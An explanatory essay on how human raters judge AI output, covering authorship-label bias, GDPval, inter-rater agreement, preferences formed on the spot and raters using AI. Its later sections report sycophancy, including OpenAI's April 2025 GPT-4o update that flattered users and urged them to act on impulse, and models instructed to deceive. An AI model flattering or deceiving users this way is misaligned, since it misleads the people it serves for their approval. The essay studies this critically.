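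Labels can also fail because people don't notice them. *Marking an informational text as AI-generated does not influence its ratings* (Hedrih, 2026) reports a German experiment in which an AI label on a short nutrition text made no meaningful difference to ratings, but only about 42 per cent of the people who saw the label recalled any mention of a source. This null result is weak evidence about raters who have worked out for themselves that a machine wrote something, since they don't depend on noticing a label. Todasco and Cesare excluded the 14 per cent of their participants who couldn't recall who the author was supposed to be, so inattention doesn't explain their result.

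The effect also depends on what people are asked to judge. Stanford HAI's *Labeling AI-Generated Content May Not Change Its Persuasiveness* describes an experiment in which 1,500 Americans read AI-written policy messages that were labelled as written by AI, labelled as written by a person, or left unlabelled. The AI label did not make the messages less persuasive, according to the researchers' paper, *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025). But a reader can think less of a message and still be persuaded by it.

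The Debrief reports that 433 people rated eight social media posts on health subjects such as food safety and heart disease. An AI label made accurate posts seem less credible but often made false ones seem more credible. If people rating AI answers react the same way, the label would narrow the gap between the ratings of good and bad answers as well as lower the average rating.

The penalty may be larger when people believe that they are seeing a mix of human and AI writing. *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026) cites an experiment with human-written Airbnb profiles in which people trusted supposedly AI-written profiles less only if they believed that they were seeing both kinds. Evaluations that compare people with AI always include both kinds. But the penalty also appeared in the poetry experiment, where each labelled group saw only one kind of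 label.

### Good work seems human

People who rate a text without a label may still form a belief about its author, and the belief and the rating can influence each other. In the poetry experiment, people in the group without labels rated each poem and then guessed whether a person or AI had written it. Chen and colleagues found that people rated the same poem 0.89 points higher when they believed it was human. This difference may not all be a penalty for seeming to be AI, because a reader who likes a poem may decide for that reason that a person wrote it.

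Liking a picture is also linked to thinking that a person made it. Chen and colleagues also analysed an online test in which 11,123 people decided whether each of 50 pictures was made by a person or AI, and most then named a favourite. People were 22 percentage points more likely to call a picture human if it was their favourite, after allowing for how human it looked to others and how often they called pictures human in general. Even among those with the lowest opinion of AI art, 47 per cent chose a favourite made by AI, and four in five of them thought a person had made it.

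Asking people to guess who made a picture before they rate it doesn't show whether the belief changed the rating. Chen and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which 65 people either rated pictures and then guessed whether a person or a machine made them, or did the reverse. The connection between guesses and ratings was the same in both orders. Only experiments that assign labels at random can show how much the belief itself changes the rating.

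### What a mistaken guess does to a comparison

If raters mistake a fraction g of the human answers for AI answers, and each of those answers loses m points as a result, the human average falls by g × m. For example, if raters mistook a third of the human answers, as judges do in many written Turing tests, and marked each one down by 6.2 per cent, the human average would fall by about 2 per cent.

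The fraction was far higher in one small study, *Ability of AI detection tools and humans to accurately identify different forms*, where raters gave a clear verdict on 18 human-written texts and called 13 of them AI-written.

But raters also recognise some of the AI's answers and mark those down. If they recognise a fraction r and the penalty is the same, the AI average falls by r × m. The human lead over the AI therefore changes by:

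(r − g) × m

The comparison is biased in favour of the people if r is larger than g, and in favour of the AI if g is larger. If the two are equal, both averages are too low by the same amount, so the difference between them is correct.

In the table, the human and AI answers are equally good. Raters give an answer 5 if they believe a person wrote it and 4 if they believe AI did.

| Raters | g | r | Human average | AI average | False lead |
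|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing at random | 0.40 | 0.40 | 4.60 | 4.60 | None |
| As in the poetry experiment | 0.45 | 0.39 | 4.55 | 4.61 | AI, 0.06 |
| Very good at spotting AI | 0.06 | 0.95 | 4.94 | 4.05 | Humans, 0.89 |
| As in the test of GPT-4.5 with a persona | 0.73 | 0.27 | 4.27 | 4.73 | AI, 0.46 |

Raters who dislike AI distort a comparison between human and machine writing most when they are good at telling the two apart. Raters who can't tell them apart distort it least, even though they mistake many people for machines. Experts who work with AI every day may be the best at recognising its writing, so an evaluator who hires experts for their judgment of quality may also get this bias.

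The example also helps explain the poetry result. If readers took 0.81 points, the label's effect, off each poem they believed was by AI, their right and wrong guesses together would have given the AI poems a false lead of about 0.05 points. The actual lead was 1.12 points, so almost all of it must have come from readers preferring what was in the poems.

The calculation assumes that raters lower a text's rating as much when they guess that AI wrote it as when the text is labeled as AI-written, and that they lower it as much when the guess is wrong as when it is right. Neither assumption is certain. A rater who only suspects AI may take off less than one who has been told.

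### GDPval

OpenAI's *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) tests whether AI can do professional work as well as people can. Professionals from 44 occupations, with an average of 14 years' experience, wrote the tasks based on their own work. One accounting task is to prepare a profit and loss statement for a music tour. The tasks took a professional seven hours on average.

For 220 of these tasks, other experts in the same occupation received the request and its reference files, and ranked two or more unlabelled pieces of finished work. Each comparison took over an hour on average. The experts judged the work of Claude Opus 4.1, the best model tested, to be as good as the human's or better in 47.6 per cent of comparisons. This result was the basis for the conclusion that the best models were approaching expert quality.

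The experts agreed with one another 71 per cent of the time. To calculate this, Patwardhan and colleagues gave each verdict a score H of 1 if the expert preferred the model's work, 0 for the human's and 0.5 for a tie. The agreement between two experts on the same piece of work is

1 − |H₁ − H₂|

so two experts who prefer different work score 0, and an expert who prefers one piece scores 0.5 with an expert who calls a tie. When OpenAI asked further experts to look at work by GPT-5 that had lost to a person's, about 23 per cent of their ratings said that the model's had been better.

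The 71 per cent agreement isn't corrected for chance. Patwardhan and colleagues consider measures such as kappa less suitable because the scores have an order, though versions of kappa for ordered scores exist. The correction matters most for weak models. Experts preferred GPT-4o's work to the human's only 12.5 per cent of the time. If there were no ties, two experts choosing at random at that rate would agree in 78 per cent of comparisons (0.875² + 0.125²). For GPT-5, which won 39 per cent of the time, they would agree in 52 per cent.

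That would help to explain why the experts agreed most about the weaker models. Patwardhan and colleagues give a similar reason, that experts seldom prefer these models' work, and add that it is easier to tell apart from a person's. We can't tell from agreement alone whether experts who recognise the machine's work agree because it is worse, because they all mark it down for being a machine's, or both.

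### Could the experts tell?

OpenAI removed the models' names from the files but left the style and content unchanged. Patwardhan and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that experts may have been able to infer which model produced a piece of work. OpenAI's models often used em dashes, Claude often wrote in the first person, and Grok sometimes called itself Grok. Over half of the PDFs GPT-5 produced also contained stray black squares until the researchers improved its instructions.

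An expert might reasonably mark down a PDF for having black squares in it, but might also infer from the squares that a machine made the document, which could lower its score further. Better instructions to GPT-5 removed the squares, reduced other formatting errors and raised its win rate by 5 percentage points. Most of the gain probably came from better documents, but some may have come from documents that were harder to recognise as machine-made.

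Patwardhan and colleagues report no guesses by the experts about who made each piece of work, so nobody can calculate g or r for GDPval. Haverals and Martin's label experiment gives a rough idea of how large the effect might be. Correct labels lowered the AI's share by 7.5 percentage points compared with no labels. If GDPval's experts had recognised all of Claude's work and penalised it as much, its 47.6 per cent would have been about 55 per cent without the penalty. That would put Claude above an even split instead of below it, but GPT-4o would remain far behind.

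This is an upper estimate, and perhaps a poor one, because choosing between two literary exercises is largely a matter of taste, while a professional who spends an hour on a spreadsheet can check whether the figures add up. The bias could also go the other way if experts mistook careful human work for a machine's.

Blind rating works best when raters don't suspect that a machine is involved. In *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test*, participants compared unlabelled moral judgments by people and AI on ten qualities, and the researchers then asked who they thought had written them. Only seven participants (2.5 per cent) suggested AI, and most thought that undergraduates had written everything. Any tendency to mark down AI writing could therefore have had almost no effect on the ratings.

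Hiding authorship from raters works less well when they know that machines are taking part and the machines have a recognisable style. SmarterArticles' *Confess and Pay* (2026) describes an experiment in which judges with graduate training in creative writing compared texts without knowing who had written them. When a model had only been given instructions, the judges preferred the human's writing 82.7 per cent of the time. After Tuhin Chakrabarty and Paramveer Dhillon trained the model further on the complete works of acclaimed authors, the judges chose the AI's writing 62 per cent of the time. The training may have improved the writing or removed the habits by which the judges recognised AI, and the preferences alone can't separate the two.

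Evaluators could measure the problem by asking raters to guess the author after they finish rating, which gives g and r. To estimate m, they would need to randomly put true and false author labels on some of the same work, because raters are more likely to guess that a person wrote work they already like. Editing every answer into one style would hide more clues, but experts are supposed to judge the layout and wording of professional documents too.

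Replacing human judges with AI may increase the effect of labels. The 13 AI models that Haverals and Martin tested chose the AI's version 29.8 per cent of the time with correct labels and 64.1 per cent with swapped ones, a difference two and a half times as large as people's. *Joules-to-GDP* (2026) uses AI judges on GDPval tasks without labels, and one of them agreed with human experts on 23 of 32 comparisons, about as often as GDPval's experts agreed with one another. But the newest models are also better than most people at recognising AI writing, so removing the label may do less to hide authorship from them.

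## How often do people disagree about which AI answer is better, and why?

When two people compare the same pair of AI answers, they typically agree on which is better 60 to 80 per cent of the time. They may disagree because one of them made a mistake, because they want different things from an answer, or because they had no preference until somebody asked for one. Only the mistakes resemble a judge's error in a Turing test, and an agreement rate doesn't show how common such mistakes are.

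### What carries over from tests with a known truth

Judges in Turing tests often confidently agree on the wrong answer, so developers can't treat agreement or confidence among raters as proof that preference labels are right. But they also can't use the error rates from Turing tests to estimate how many preference labels are wrong, because telling people from machines is a different task from judging which answer is better.

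A more basic objection is that there may be no single right answer about which response is better, as there is about whether a writer is a person or a machine. *Hidden Consensus* (Chua, Lee and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of the date of Malaysia's independence. One answer is 1957, when the Federation of Malaya became independent, and another is 1963, when Malaya, Sabah, Sarawak and Singapore formed Malaysia. A rater who prefers either year isn't necessarily mistaken.

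To see how common such cases are, Chua and colleagues asked 20 Malaysians to mark each AI answer as acceptable or not, instead of choosing a winner. Each of 107 prompts had three answers and three raters. On 85 prompts (79 per cent), a majority of the raters accepted two or more answers.

That figure is weaker evidence than it looks, because the raters accepted 65 per cent of all answers. If they had accepted answers at random at that rate, each answer would have had a 72 per cent chance of being accepted by a majority, and about 80 per cent of prompts would have had two or more answers that a majority accepted. The study shows that these raters often accepted several answers, but not that they agreed on which ones. A rater can also accept two answers and still think one is better.

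The objection holds for matters of taste but not for matters of fact. Many answers involve both, so we need evidence to tell how much disagreement comes from error.

### Agreement rates since 2022

Two companies measured agreement in early work on training assistants. For *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the InstructGPT paper, OpenAI hired about 40 contractors, chosen partly for their ability to spot harmful answers. A second group from the same agencies took no screening test, but its members agreed with one another slightly more often than the first group's did. Anthropic's *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) reports lower agreement and calls it poor, but it compares the company's researchers with crowdworkers rather than crowdworkers with each other.

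A year later, *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023) reported votes by 58 people, mostly graduate students, on six models' answers to 80 questions. They agreed with each other 63 per cent of the time with tie votes included and 81 per cent of the time with tie votes excluded.

Most disagreements in two newer studies also involved ties. In *Distill, Debate, Discover* (2026), two people comparing AI-generated research ideas gave the same verdict only 44 per cent of the time. They chose opposite winners in 10 per cent of cases, and in the rest one called a tie and the other picked a winner. In *Diffusion Large Language Models as Judges* (2026), 63 per cent of the disagreements among raters had one rater calling a tie and another picking a winner.

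Other recent figures come from different tasks. *SciArena* (2025) describes a website where researchers vote on AI answers to scientific questions. Raters for *PrivacyAlign* (2026) compared responses by AI agents that handle private information, and raters for *STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026) chose the more persuasive of two arguments.

| Source | Whose verdicts | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT, 2022 | Screened contractors | 73% |
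| | Unscreened contractors | 77% |
| Anthropic, 2022 | Researchers and crowdworkers | 63% |
| MT-Bench, 2023, first answers | Mostly graduate students | 63%, or 81% without ties |
| Patwardhan and colleagues, 2025 | Experts in 44 occupations | 71%, with half credit for some ties |
| *SciArena*, 2025 | Researchers in related fields | 82% |
| *STATe-of-Thoughts*, 2026 | People judging persuasiveness | 56% |
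| *PrivacyAlign*, 2026 | People judging AI agents | 78% |
| *Distill, Debate, Discover*, 2026 | People judging research ideas | 44%, or 90% without opposite choices |

The table can't show whether raters agree more than they used to, because the tasks differ too much. Even within one study, *HREF* (2024), average agreement among the four people who judged each pair ranged from 60 to 74 per cent across 11 kinds of request.

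Some of the agreement in every figure is due to chance. Two people choosing at random between two arguments would agree half of the time, so 56 per cent agreement on persuasiveness is barely better than chance. In *PrivacyAlign*, raters chose between responses and also marked whether each one left out something it should have included. They agreed on 76 per cent of these marks, but they reported an omission in only 16.5 per cent of responses, and two people marking at random at that rate would agree 72 per cent of the time. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.12 for omissions and 0.61 for preferences.

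### From agreement to accuracy

Suppose that one answer in every pair really is better, and that each of two raters picks it with probability *a*, independently of the other. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, so their rate of agreement P is:

P = a² + (1 − a)²

Solving for *a*, and assuming that raters do better than guessing, gives:

a = ½ × (1 + √(2P − 1))

Agreement of 73 per cent, as among InstructGPT's screened contractors, implies an accuracy of about 0.84. Agreement of 63 per cent implies about 0.75.

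The second result doesn't really apply to Anthropic's crowdworkers, because the formula assumes two equally accurate raters. In earlier OpenAI work on summaries, researchers agreed with one another 73 per cent of the time, which implies an accuracy of 0.84. If Anthropic's researchers were that accurate, their 63 per cent agreement with the crowdworkers would put the crowdworkers' accuracy at about 0.69. If the researchers were never wrong, the crowdworkers' accuracy would be 0.63.

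An accuracy of 0.84 is the most favourable reading of 73 per cent agreement, because it assumes that all pairs are equally hard. If raters instead always recognised the better answer in 46 per cent of pairs and guessed in the other 54 per cent, they would agree on 46 + 27 = 73 per cent of pairs but also be right only 73 per cent of the time. If raters never do worse than guessing, 73 per cent agreement is consistent with any average accuracy between 0.73 and 0.84.

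The Turing tests show why it matters whether raters do better than guessing. The equation for P has a second solution, in which raters who agree 73 per cent of the time are right only 16 per cent of the time. Judges who faced GPT-4.5 with a persona were right in 27 per cent of games. By the formula, two such judges would agree about 61 per cent of the time, as often as two judges who were right in 73 per cent of games. Without an answer key, agreement can't show whether raters are mostly right or mostly wrong.

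The calculation fails if raters differ in taste. Suppose one rater likes brief answers and another likes detailed ones, and as a result they agree on only 73 per cent of pairs. Even if both report their own preferences perfectly, the formula gives each an error rate of about one in six.

### Mistakes

Some labels look like mistakes to people who check them. Three *SciArena* researchers reviewed 133 votes by visitors to the site. They judged 74 per cent clearly reasonable, 17 per cent debatable and 9 per cent wrong, meaning that most reviewers would probably disagree with them. Only one person reviewed each vote, so these figures also reflect the reviewers' own tastes and errors.

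*HumanAgencyBench* (2025) included a similar check. 468 people and an AI judge, OpenAI's o3, scored the same 900 AI responses on how well they supported the user's ability to make their own decisions. When the researchers inspected cases where people and o3 differed, they tended to side with o3 and suggested that the people may have lacked knowledge or spent too little time. But the researchers had written o3's instructions, so o3's scores may simply have reflected their idea of what to look for.

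In the MT-Bench study, when a rater's choice differed from GPT-4's, the researchers showed the rater GPT-4's judgment. Raters called it reasonable in 75 per cent of these cases and were willing to change their own choice in 34 per cent. Some presumably noticed they had made a mistake. Others may have deferred to a confident explanation, or had a preference so weak that any argument would have changed it.

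Counting disagreements also misses the mistakes that raters share, since two raters can agree on the worse answer if neither clicks a broken link. Anthropic's crowdworkers often preferred answers containing web addresses that didn't work, and the researchers hadn't expected them to check many facts.

### Different tastes and different standards

Mistakes seem to explain only a minority of disagreements. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) examined the individual votes behind two public data sets, MultiPref (about 10,000 pairs of answers) and HelpSteer2 (about 12,000). In 39 per cent of MultiPref pairs and 24 per cent of HelpSteer2 pairs, raters preferred different answers and at least one of them felt strongly. Raters felt strongly on both sides in 11 and 15 per cent of all pairs, respectively.

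The researchers then read a sample of the contested pairs and recorded what the raters seemed to disagree about. One pair could have several causes. These were the main ones:

| Apparent cause | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 38% | 44% |
| Format, such as lists and headings | 20% | 32% |
| A request with several meanings | 20% | 22% |
| Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Errors in an answer | 14% | 24% |
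| Which of two refusals was better | 20% | 0% |

In one case, someone asked whether a gold or a silver necklace made a better gift. One answer was 356 words long and the other was 53. Zhang, Wang and colleagues conclude that most disagreement reflects personal preference rather than error.

This is plausible, but the researchers can't establish why each rater chose as they did by reading the answers. A person might pick the 356-word answer because they like detail, or because they skimmed it and assumed that a long answer must be good. Only the first reason reflects a preference worth recording. The researchers agreed only moderately about the causes, with kappas of 0.59 and 0.58.

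Developers may never see these disagreements. The usual public version of HelpSteer2 leaves out pairs with high disagreement, so Zhang, Wang and colleagues had to obtain the individual votes to study them.

Professional training doesn't necessarily give people the same standards. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026), three psychiatrists scored 360 AI answers to invented messages about mental health. They first spent 90 minutes practising with the scoring guide and discussing their differences, then scored each answer from 1 to 5 on eight qualities without knowing which model had written it.

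The researchers measured reliability with the intraclass correlation, which estimates the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between the answers. It ranged from 0.09 to 0.30 across the eight qualities, where 1 is perfect. The psychiatrists differed more over answers about hallucinations and suicide than over answers about attention disorders. The correlation can also be low when all the answers are similarly good, because there is little real variation to detect, but that can't explain the pattern in the scores for "boundaries".

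Psychiatrists rated whether each answer made the AI's limits clear. One of them, Expert C, gave 332 of the 360 answers a 2. Expert A gave 170 answers a 4, and Expert C gave 163 of those a 2. In interviews afterwards, Expert C said that to score high, the AI had to remind users that it was an AI and not a professional. Expert A was satisfied if the answer didn't claim to be therapy and suggested professional help. Averaging a 4 and a 2 gives a 3, which matches neither standard. Recruiting more psychiatrists would show how common each standard is, but it wouldn't settle which one to use.

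Jafari and colleagues also trace the other disagreements to coherent clinical philosophies, but the evidence is less clear. They write that 5 was the best score on every quality, yet they take Expert C's high scores for harm to mean that this psychiatrist saw more danger than the others. If 5 was the best score, those high scores mean Expert C saw less danger, which doesn't fit the description of a uniformly strict rater. The psychiatrists were also interviewed after they had done the scoring, so they may have made their reasoning sound neater than it was at the time.

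Researchers create some disagreement by asking for a single verdict on several qualities. Two people may see the same merits in two answers and still disagree about whether a slightly risky but useful answer beats a cautious one. In *Safe RLHF* (2023), crowdworkers agreed 62 per cent of the time when they gave one verdict covering both helpfulness and safety. When they judged the two separately, they agreed 69 per cent of the time on helpfulness and 67 per cent on safety. Raters in *RMB* (2024) agreed on 70 per cent of pairs when judging helpfulness and 86 per cent when judging harmlessness. *Beyond Consensus* (2026) separates disagreement that comes from the text, from the task design and from the raters, and notes that these can combine.

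### Asking the same rater twice

Asking the same person a question twice helps to separate lasting differences between raters from random slips. Experts for *SciArena* judged some pairs of answers again after at least two weeks and matched their own earlier verdicts 94 per cent of the time. A second expert from a closely related field matched the first 82 per cent of the time. Random slips alone would make the two rates about the same, so the gap probably reflects some lasting differences between experts.

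The accuracy formula can give a rough size for the lasting differences. Let t be the share of pairs on which two experts hold opposite settled views. When their settled views match, they should agree 94 per cent of the time, like one expert judging twice. When their views are opposed, they agree only if one of them slips, which happens 6 per cent of the time:

(1 − t) × 0.94 + t × 0.06 = 0.82

This gives a t of about 0.14, so the experts would hold opposite settled views on about one pair in seven. The estimate is rough because voters could also call a tie or reject both answers, and some experts may have remembered their first verdict. A settled view can also be wrong. A biologist with a false belief about a protein will probably vote the same way two weeks later.

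Other raters are much less consistent over time. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), people compared two AI answers to questions they had once asked ChatGPT. Only one answer drew on stored information about them. Three days later, ten participants judged 75 pairs again without seeing their earlier choices.

| First verdict | Preferred the same answer again |
|---|---|
| "Much better" | 34 of 46 (74%) |
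| "Slightly better" | 17 of 29 (59%) |
| Both | 51 of 75 (68%) |

These raters were choosing which answer they would prefer to receive to their own question, so nobody else was better placed to judge. The researchers had also selected pairs with substantial differences. Even so, the participants did not repeat their choice in almost a third of cases, though some may have switched to "about the same" rather than to the other answer. Ten people are too few to give a precise rate. Because of this result, the researchers used only the "much better" labels when they tested their reward model.

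How often raters repeat their earlier judgments therefore depends a good deal on the task and the people. In *Designing a Robust LLM-Based Evaluation System for Agentic AI in Drug Discovery* (2026), raters who saw five of their questions a second time gave exactly the same score 82 per cent of the time, a rate between those in the other two studies.

### Preferences made up on the spot

People who change their verdicts may have been careless, or they may have had no settled preference to report. Ghafouri and colleagues draw on sixty years of research into surveys and decisions. In one classic study, people answered the same political questions months apart, and their earlier and later answers to several questions were only weakly related. Respondents often answer to be cooperative or to avoid seeming ignorant, and far fewer give an opinion when "I don't know" is an option.

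Ghafouri and colleagues distinguish having no opinion from forming one while answering. A response given without an opinion carries no information about what the rater values, while an opinion formed during the task carries some but depends on what comes to mind at the time. Someone who prefers answer A on three occasions out of four has a weak preference for A, and the researchers accept that a developer can reasonably train a model on that preference.

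They found examples of both in PRISM, a data set in which people scored AI replies out of 100. One person gave the same reply to "Hello" a 10, a 50 and a 100. Another scored a neutral reply about whether Kanye West was a good role model at 87 and then 54, and may have found it balanced one time and evasive the other.

Ghafouri and colleagues classified 44 cases in which a person had scored identical replies at least 15 points apart. They attributed 57 per cent to having no real opinion and 32 per cent to opinions formed on the spot. They had picked these cases for being inconsistent, so the percentages don't show how many labels in general lack a preference behind them. The classification also rests largely on what the reply was about. The researchers assume that nobody could have a settled view of a greeting, but a careless rater with a settled view would give the same inconsistent scores.

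A second data set, PluriHarms, shows how much wording can matter. Raters scored how harmful various requests were, and some requests asked for the same thing in different words. When the same person scored two such requests, the scores differed by more than 30 points out of 100 in 17 per cent of cases. One rater gave the maximum harm score to a request to override a nuclear reactor's safety systems and a zero to another request for much the same thing.

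Both data sets contain scores, whereas preference labels are usually choices between two answers. People may use a 100-point scale erratically and still choose consistently between two answers, and Ghafouri and colleagues grant that choosing can be a more direct task. But pairing answers doesn't seem to remove the inconsistency. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, raters who had called one answer "slightly better" picked it again only 59 per cent of the time.

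### When a rater asks an AI

Some labels may not record a human judgment. In 2023, Veselovsky, Ribeiro and West estimated that 33 to 46 per cent of crowdworkers on a summary-writing task had used a language model. They looked for signs of this in the workers' keystrokes and summaries. A rater who pastes two answers into a chatbot and clicks on the one it recommends leaves much less evidence.

Some developers allow raters to use AI within limits. In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) let raters consult search engines and AI assistants when labelling pairs of answers. They required raters to check facts with a search engine and run code with an AI model, but didn't let them leave the whole decision to an AI. They still call the result "human annotation". The checks should catch errors that a reader would miss, but the label doesn't show whether the rater checked the AI's advice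 or merely followed it.

Raters who follow an AI can make a data set look more reliable. In *Distill, Debate, Discover*, two people gave the same verdict 44 per cent of the time, a person and an AI judge about 64 per cent, and two AI judges 82 per cent. If a third of the human raters had secretly submitted an AI's verdicts, agreement among the supposed humans would have risen to:

(4/9 × 44%) + (4/9 × 64%) + (1/9 × 82%) ≈ 57%

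The extra agreement would not be evidence of what people prefer, and it could be skewed towards particular kinds of answer. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, AI judges chose the personalised answer substantially more often than the users did, so a rater who relied on such a judge would have made personalisation seem more popular than it was.

Evaluators have good reason to screen for raters who use AI, but screening can also exclude honest raters. Suppose that 200 of 1,000 raters use AI, and an evaluator tries to identify them by asking all the raters to explain their choices in writing and looking for explanations written by a machine. The live judges in the 2025 study by Rathi and colleagues caught 60 per cent of machines and mistook 29 per cent of people for them. An evaluator with the same error rates would dismiss 120 of the AI users and 232 honest raters, so about two thirds of those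 dismissed would be honest. Even an evaluator who caught 95 per cent of the AI users and wrongly flagged only 6 per cent of the others would dismiss 48 honest raters along with 190 AI users. This is the confederate effect again, but here people mistaken for machines lose paid work, and their preferences are left out of the data set.

Screening raters by how often they agree with others can exclude careful raters along with careless ones. *Diffusion Large Language Models as Judges* left out one of its six raters, who agreed with the other five less (0.49) than they agreed with each other (0.56). That rater may have been careless or may have had different tastes, and the agreement figures can't show which. If many of the remaining raters use similar AI models, the one who disagrees with them may be the one working without AI.

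Removing inconsistent raters can change the results too. In PluriHarms, the less consistent half of the raters scored requests as about 13 points less harmful than the more consistent half. When Ghafouri and colleagues removed the highly inconsistent raters, the majority verdict on harmfulness changed for 18.6 per cent of requests. The new verdicts are probably better if those raters were answering carelessly, but if they were torn about borderline requests, the filter has removed people who doubted that the requests were harmful.

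## When raters agree, what do they get wrong?

Raters who agree can still overlook false statements in confident prose, mark down answers that contradict the raters' own views, and approve wrong answers that look right. The evidence comes from experiments in which researchers could check ratings against facts or a more careful review. The three best-known experiments date from 2023 and 2024 and used models that developers have since replaced. Later work has confirmed much of their findings but changed the account of flattery.

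### Confident answers

In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) had crowdworkers look for particular faults in news summaries, product descriptions and how-to instructions written by several language models. Hidden instructions to the models made some answers sound assertive and others cautious. The researchers then checked a sample themselves, as a substitute for expert review.

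| Style of answer | Crowdworkers reported factual errors in | Researchers found factual errors in |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| No instruction about style | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The crowdworkers ranked the three styles in the opposite order from the researchers. They reported the fewest errors in the assertive answers, where the researchers found the most.

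The researchers' own ranking could be due to chance. They checked 300 answers in five styles, or about 60 in each, so 24.6 and 12.5 per cent represent only about 14 and 6 errors. But chance can't explain why crowdworkers reported about a tenth as many errors in assertive answers as the researchers did.

The raters' level of agreement did little to reveal such mistakes. In an earlier part of the study, agreement among crowdworkers judging factual errors was 0.64 on Gwet's AC1, which corrects for chance as kappa does, and the researchers considered that good.

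Raters were instructed to check facts on Wikipedia or Google. They earned 60 pence for checking two answers for seven kinds of fault. Median pay across the study was just over £13 an hour, so a typical pair probably took less than three minutes, which isn't long enough to look up much.

Raters' general impressions also affected their verdicts. When Hosking and colleagues swapped in an answer to a different question, raters correctly called it irrelevant, but they also reported more factual errors in it, even though answering the wrong question doesn't make a statement false.

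A separate group scored the answers for overall quality. Refusing to answer lowered these scores most, and factual errors lowered them much less. More assertive answers scored higher (a correlation of 0.68), though this may be because good answers sound more assertive.

### Answers that agree with the user

AI researchers call a model's tendency to flatter users and adopt their views "sycophancy". In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) checked 15,000 of Anthropic's preference labels for signs that raters reward it. They used GPT-4 to compare each pair of answers on 23 features, then used a statistical model to estimate how well each feature predicted the rater's choice. Matching the user's beliefs was among the best predictors of which answer raters preferred. Raters also tended to favor truthful answers, and no single feature changed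 an answer's chance of being chosen by more than about 6 percentage points.

They then tested the preference directly with 266 common misconceptions. For each one, five crowdworkers chose between an answer that corrected the user and one that agreed. Most preferred the correction, but they did so less reliably when the misconception was harder to recognise as false.

This was a severe test. A model instructed to deceive wrote the agreeing answers, the researchers used the most convincing of 4,096 attempts, and the crowdworkers couldn't look anything up. But the crowdworkers were judging somebody else's misconception, so they had no belief of their own to defend.

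The results for the hardest items may also reflect mistakes in the answer key. Sharma and colleagues measured difficulty by Claude 2's estimate of how likely each statement was to be true, which would tend to put true or partly true statements in the hardest group. One of the hardest was "vegan diets can prevent chronic disease", and a rater who agreed with it was not plainly wrong. The researchers acknowledge that some of the statements they treated as misconceptions may be true.

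In later experiments, people rated replies that a chatbot had written to them. Participants in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) rated a sycophantic model's answers about 9 per cent higher in quality than another model's, trusted the sycophantic model more, and were more willing to use it again.

But people reward flattery only up to a point. In *Sycophancy Through a Five-Level AI Response Validation Framework* (2026), ratings rose as answers went from critical to neutral or supportive, then fell when the answers became openly sycophantic.

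Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, suggest that disagreement lowers approval of a model more than extra flattery raises it. They tested GPT-5.4-mini with instructions to be objective, mildly sycophantic or strongly sycophantic, and with no instructions. When a simulated user kept arguing for wrong answers, the objective version was right 81.9 per cent of the time, the uninstructed version 59.6 per cent and the strongly sycophantic version 8.7 per cent.

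About 400 people then each used one of the four versions, either to discuss policies such as a four-day working week or to get feedback on emails they had written. They found the objective version less respectful and less satisfying than any of the others. Neither sycophantic version scored significantly higher than the ordinary one, but each study had about 50 people per version, so the researchers could have missed a modest difference.

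The accuracy figures come from a separate test, and a debate about the working week has no single correct answer, so these people weren't choosing falsehood over truth. They may have disliked being contradicted, or the way the model contradicted them. Their final emails were about equally good whichever version they had used.

It is less clear how much such ratings cause sycophancy in models. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, measured sycophancy after each stage of training in three families of small open models. When the models had only been trained to imitate example answers, their sycophancy scores were already at least 92 per cent of what they were after preference training. Preference training raised the score in four of nine comparisons, by 4.2 percentage points on average.

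The labels may still have contributed to the sycophancy. In all three families, the preferred answers in the training data leaned more towards sycophancy than the rejected ones, by a measure based on the models' internal activity. Many of the example answers also came from larger models that had already been through preference training.

*Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) found that models rarely abandoned an answer when challenged before they were trained as assistants, but every later version did. Yang and colleagues found high rates of similar behaviour even in base models, which have not yet been trained as assistants. The two studies disagree about where the behaviour starts, but neither supports blaming preference labels alone.

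### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how user approval contributed to a sycophantic update to GPT-4o, then a model in ChatGPT. According to OpenAI, the version released on 24 and 25 April 2025 flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial. One added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. OpenAI says this signal is often useful, because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but that users' feedback can favour agreeable answers. Its early assessment was that the changes together had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

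OpenAI's tests didn't stop the launch. Scores on its standard evaluations generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, and several were concerned about its tone. But nobody had asked them to look for sycophancy, and OpenAI's required pre-release tests didn't measure it. OpenAI gave the users' approval more weight than the testers' concerns and released the model.

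By Sunday 27 April OpenAI had decided the model's behaviour was unacceptable. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday. It then promised to add sycophancy tests, to let personality or honesty problems block a launch even when user tests look good, to give more weight to expert testers, and to let volunteers try some models early. In its first post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, it also said it would give long-term user satisfaction more weight when using feedback.

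OpenAI changed several things at once and published no figures, so outsiders can't tell how much the thumbs-up data contributed. User feedback also helped expose the problem after launch. Users could evidently recognise the flattery, even though a small test had produced a favourable result without revealing it.

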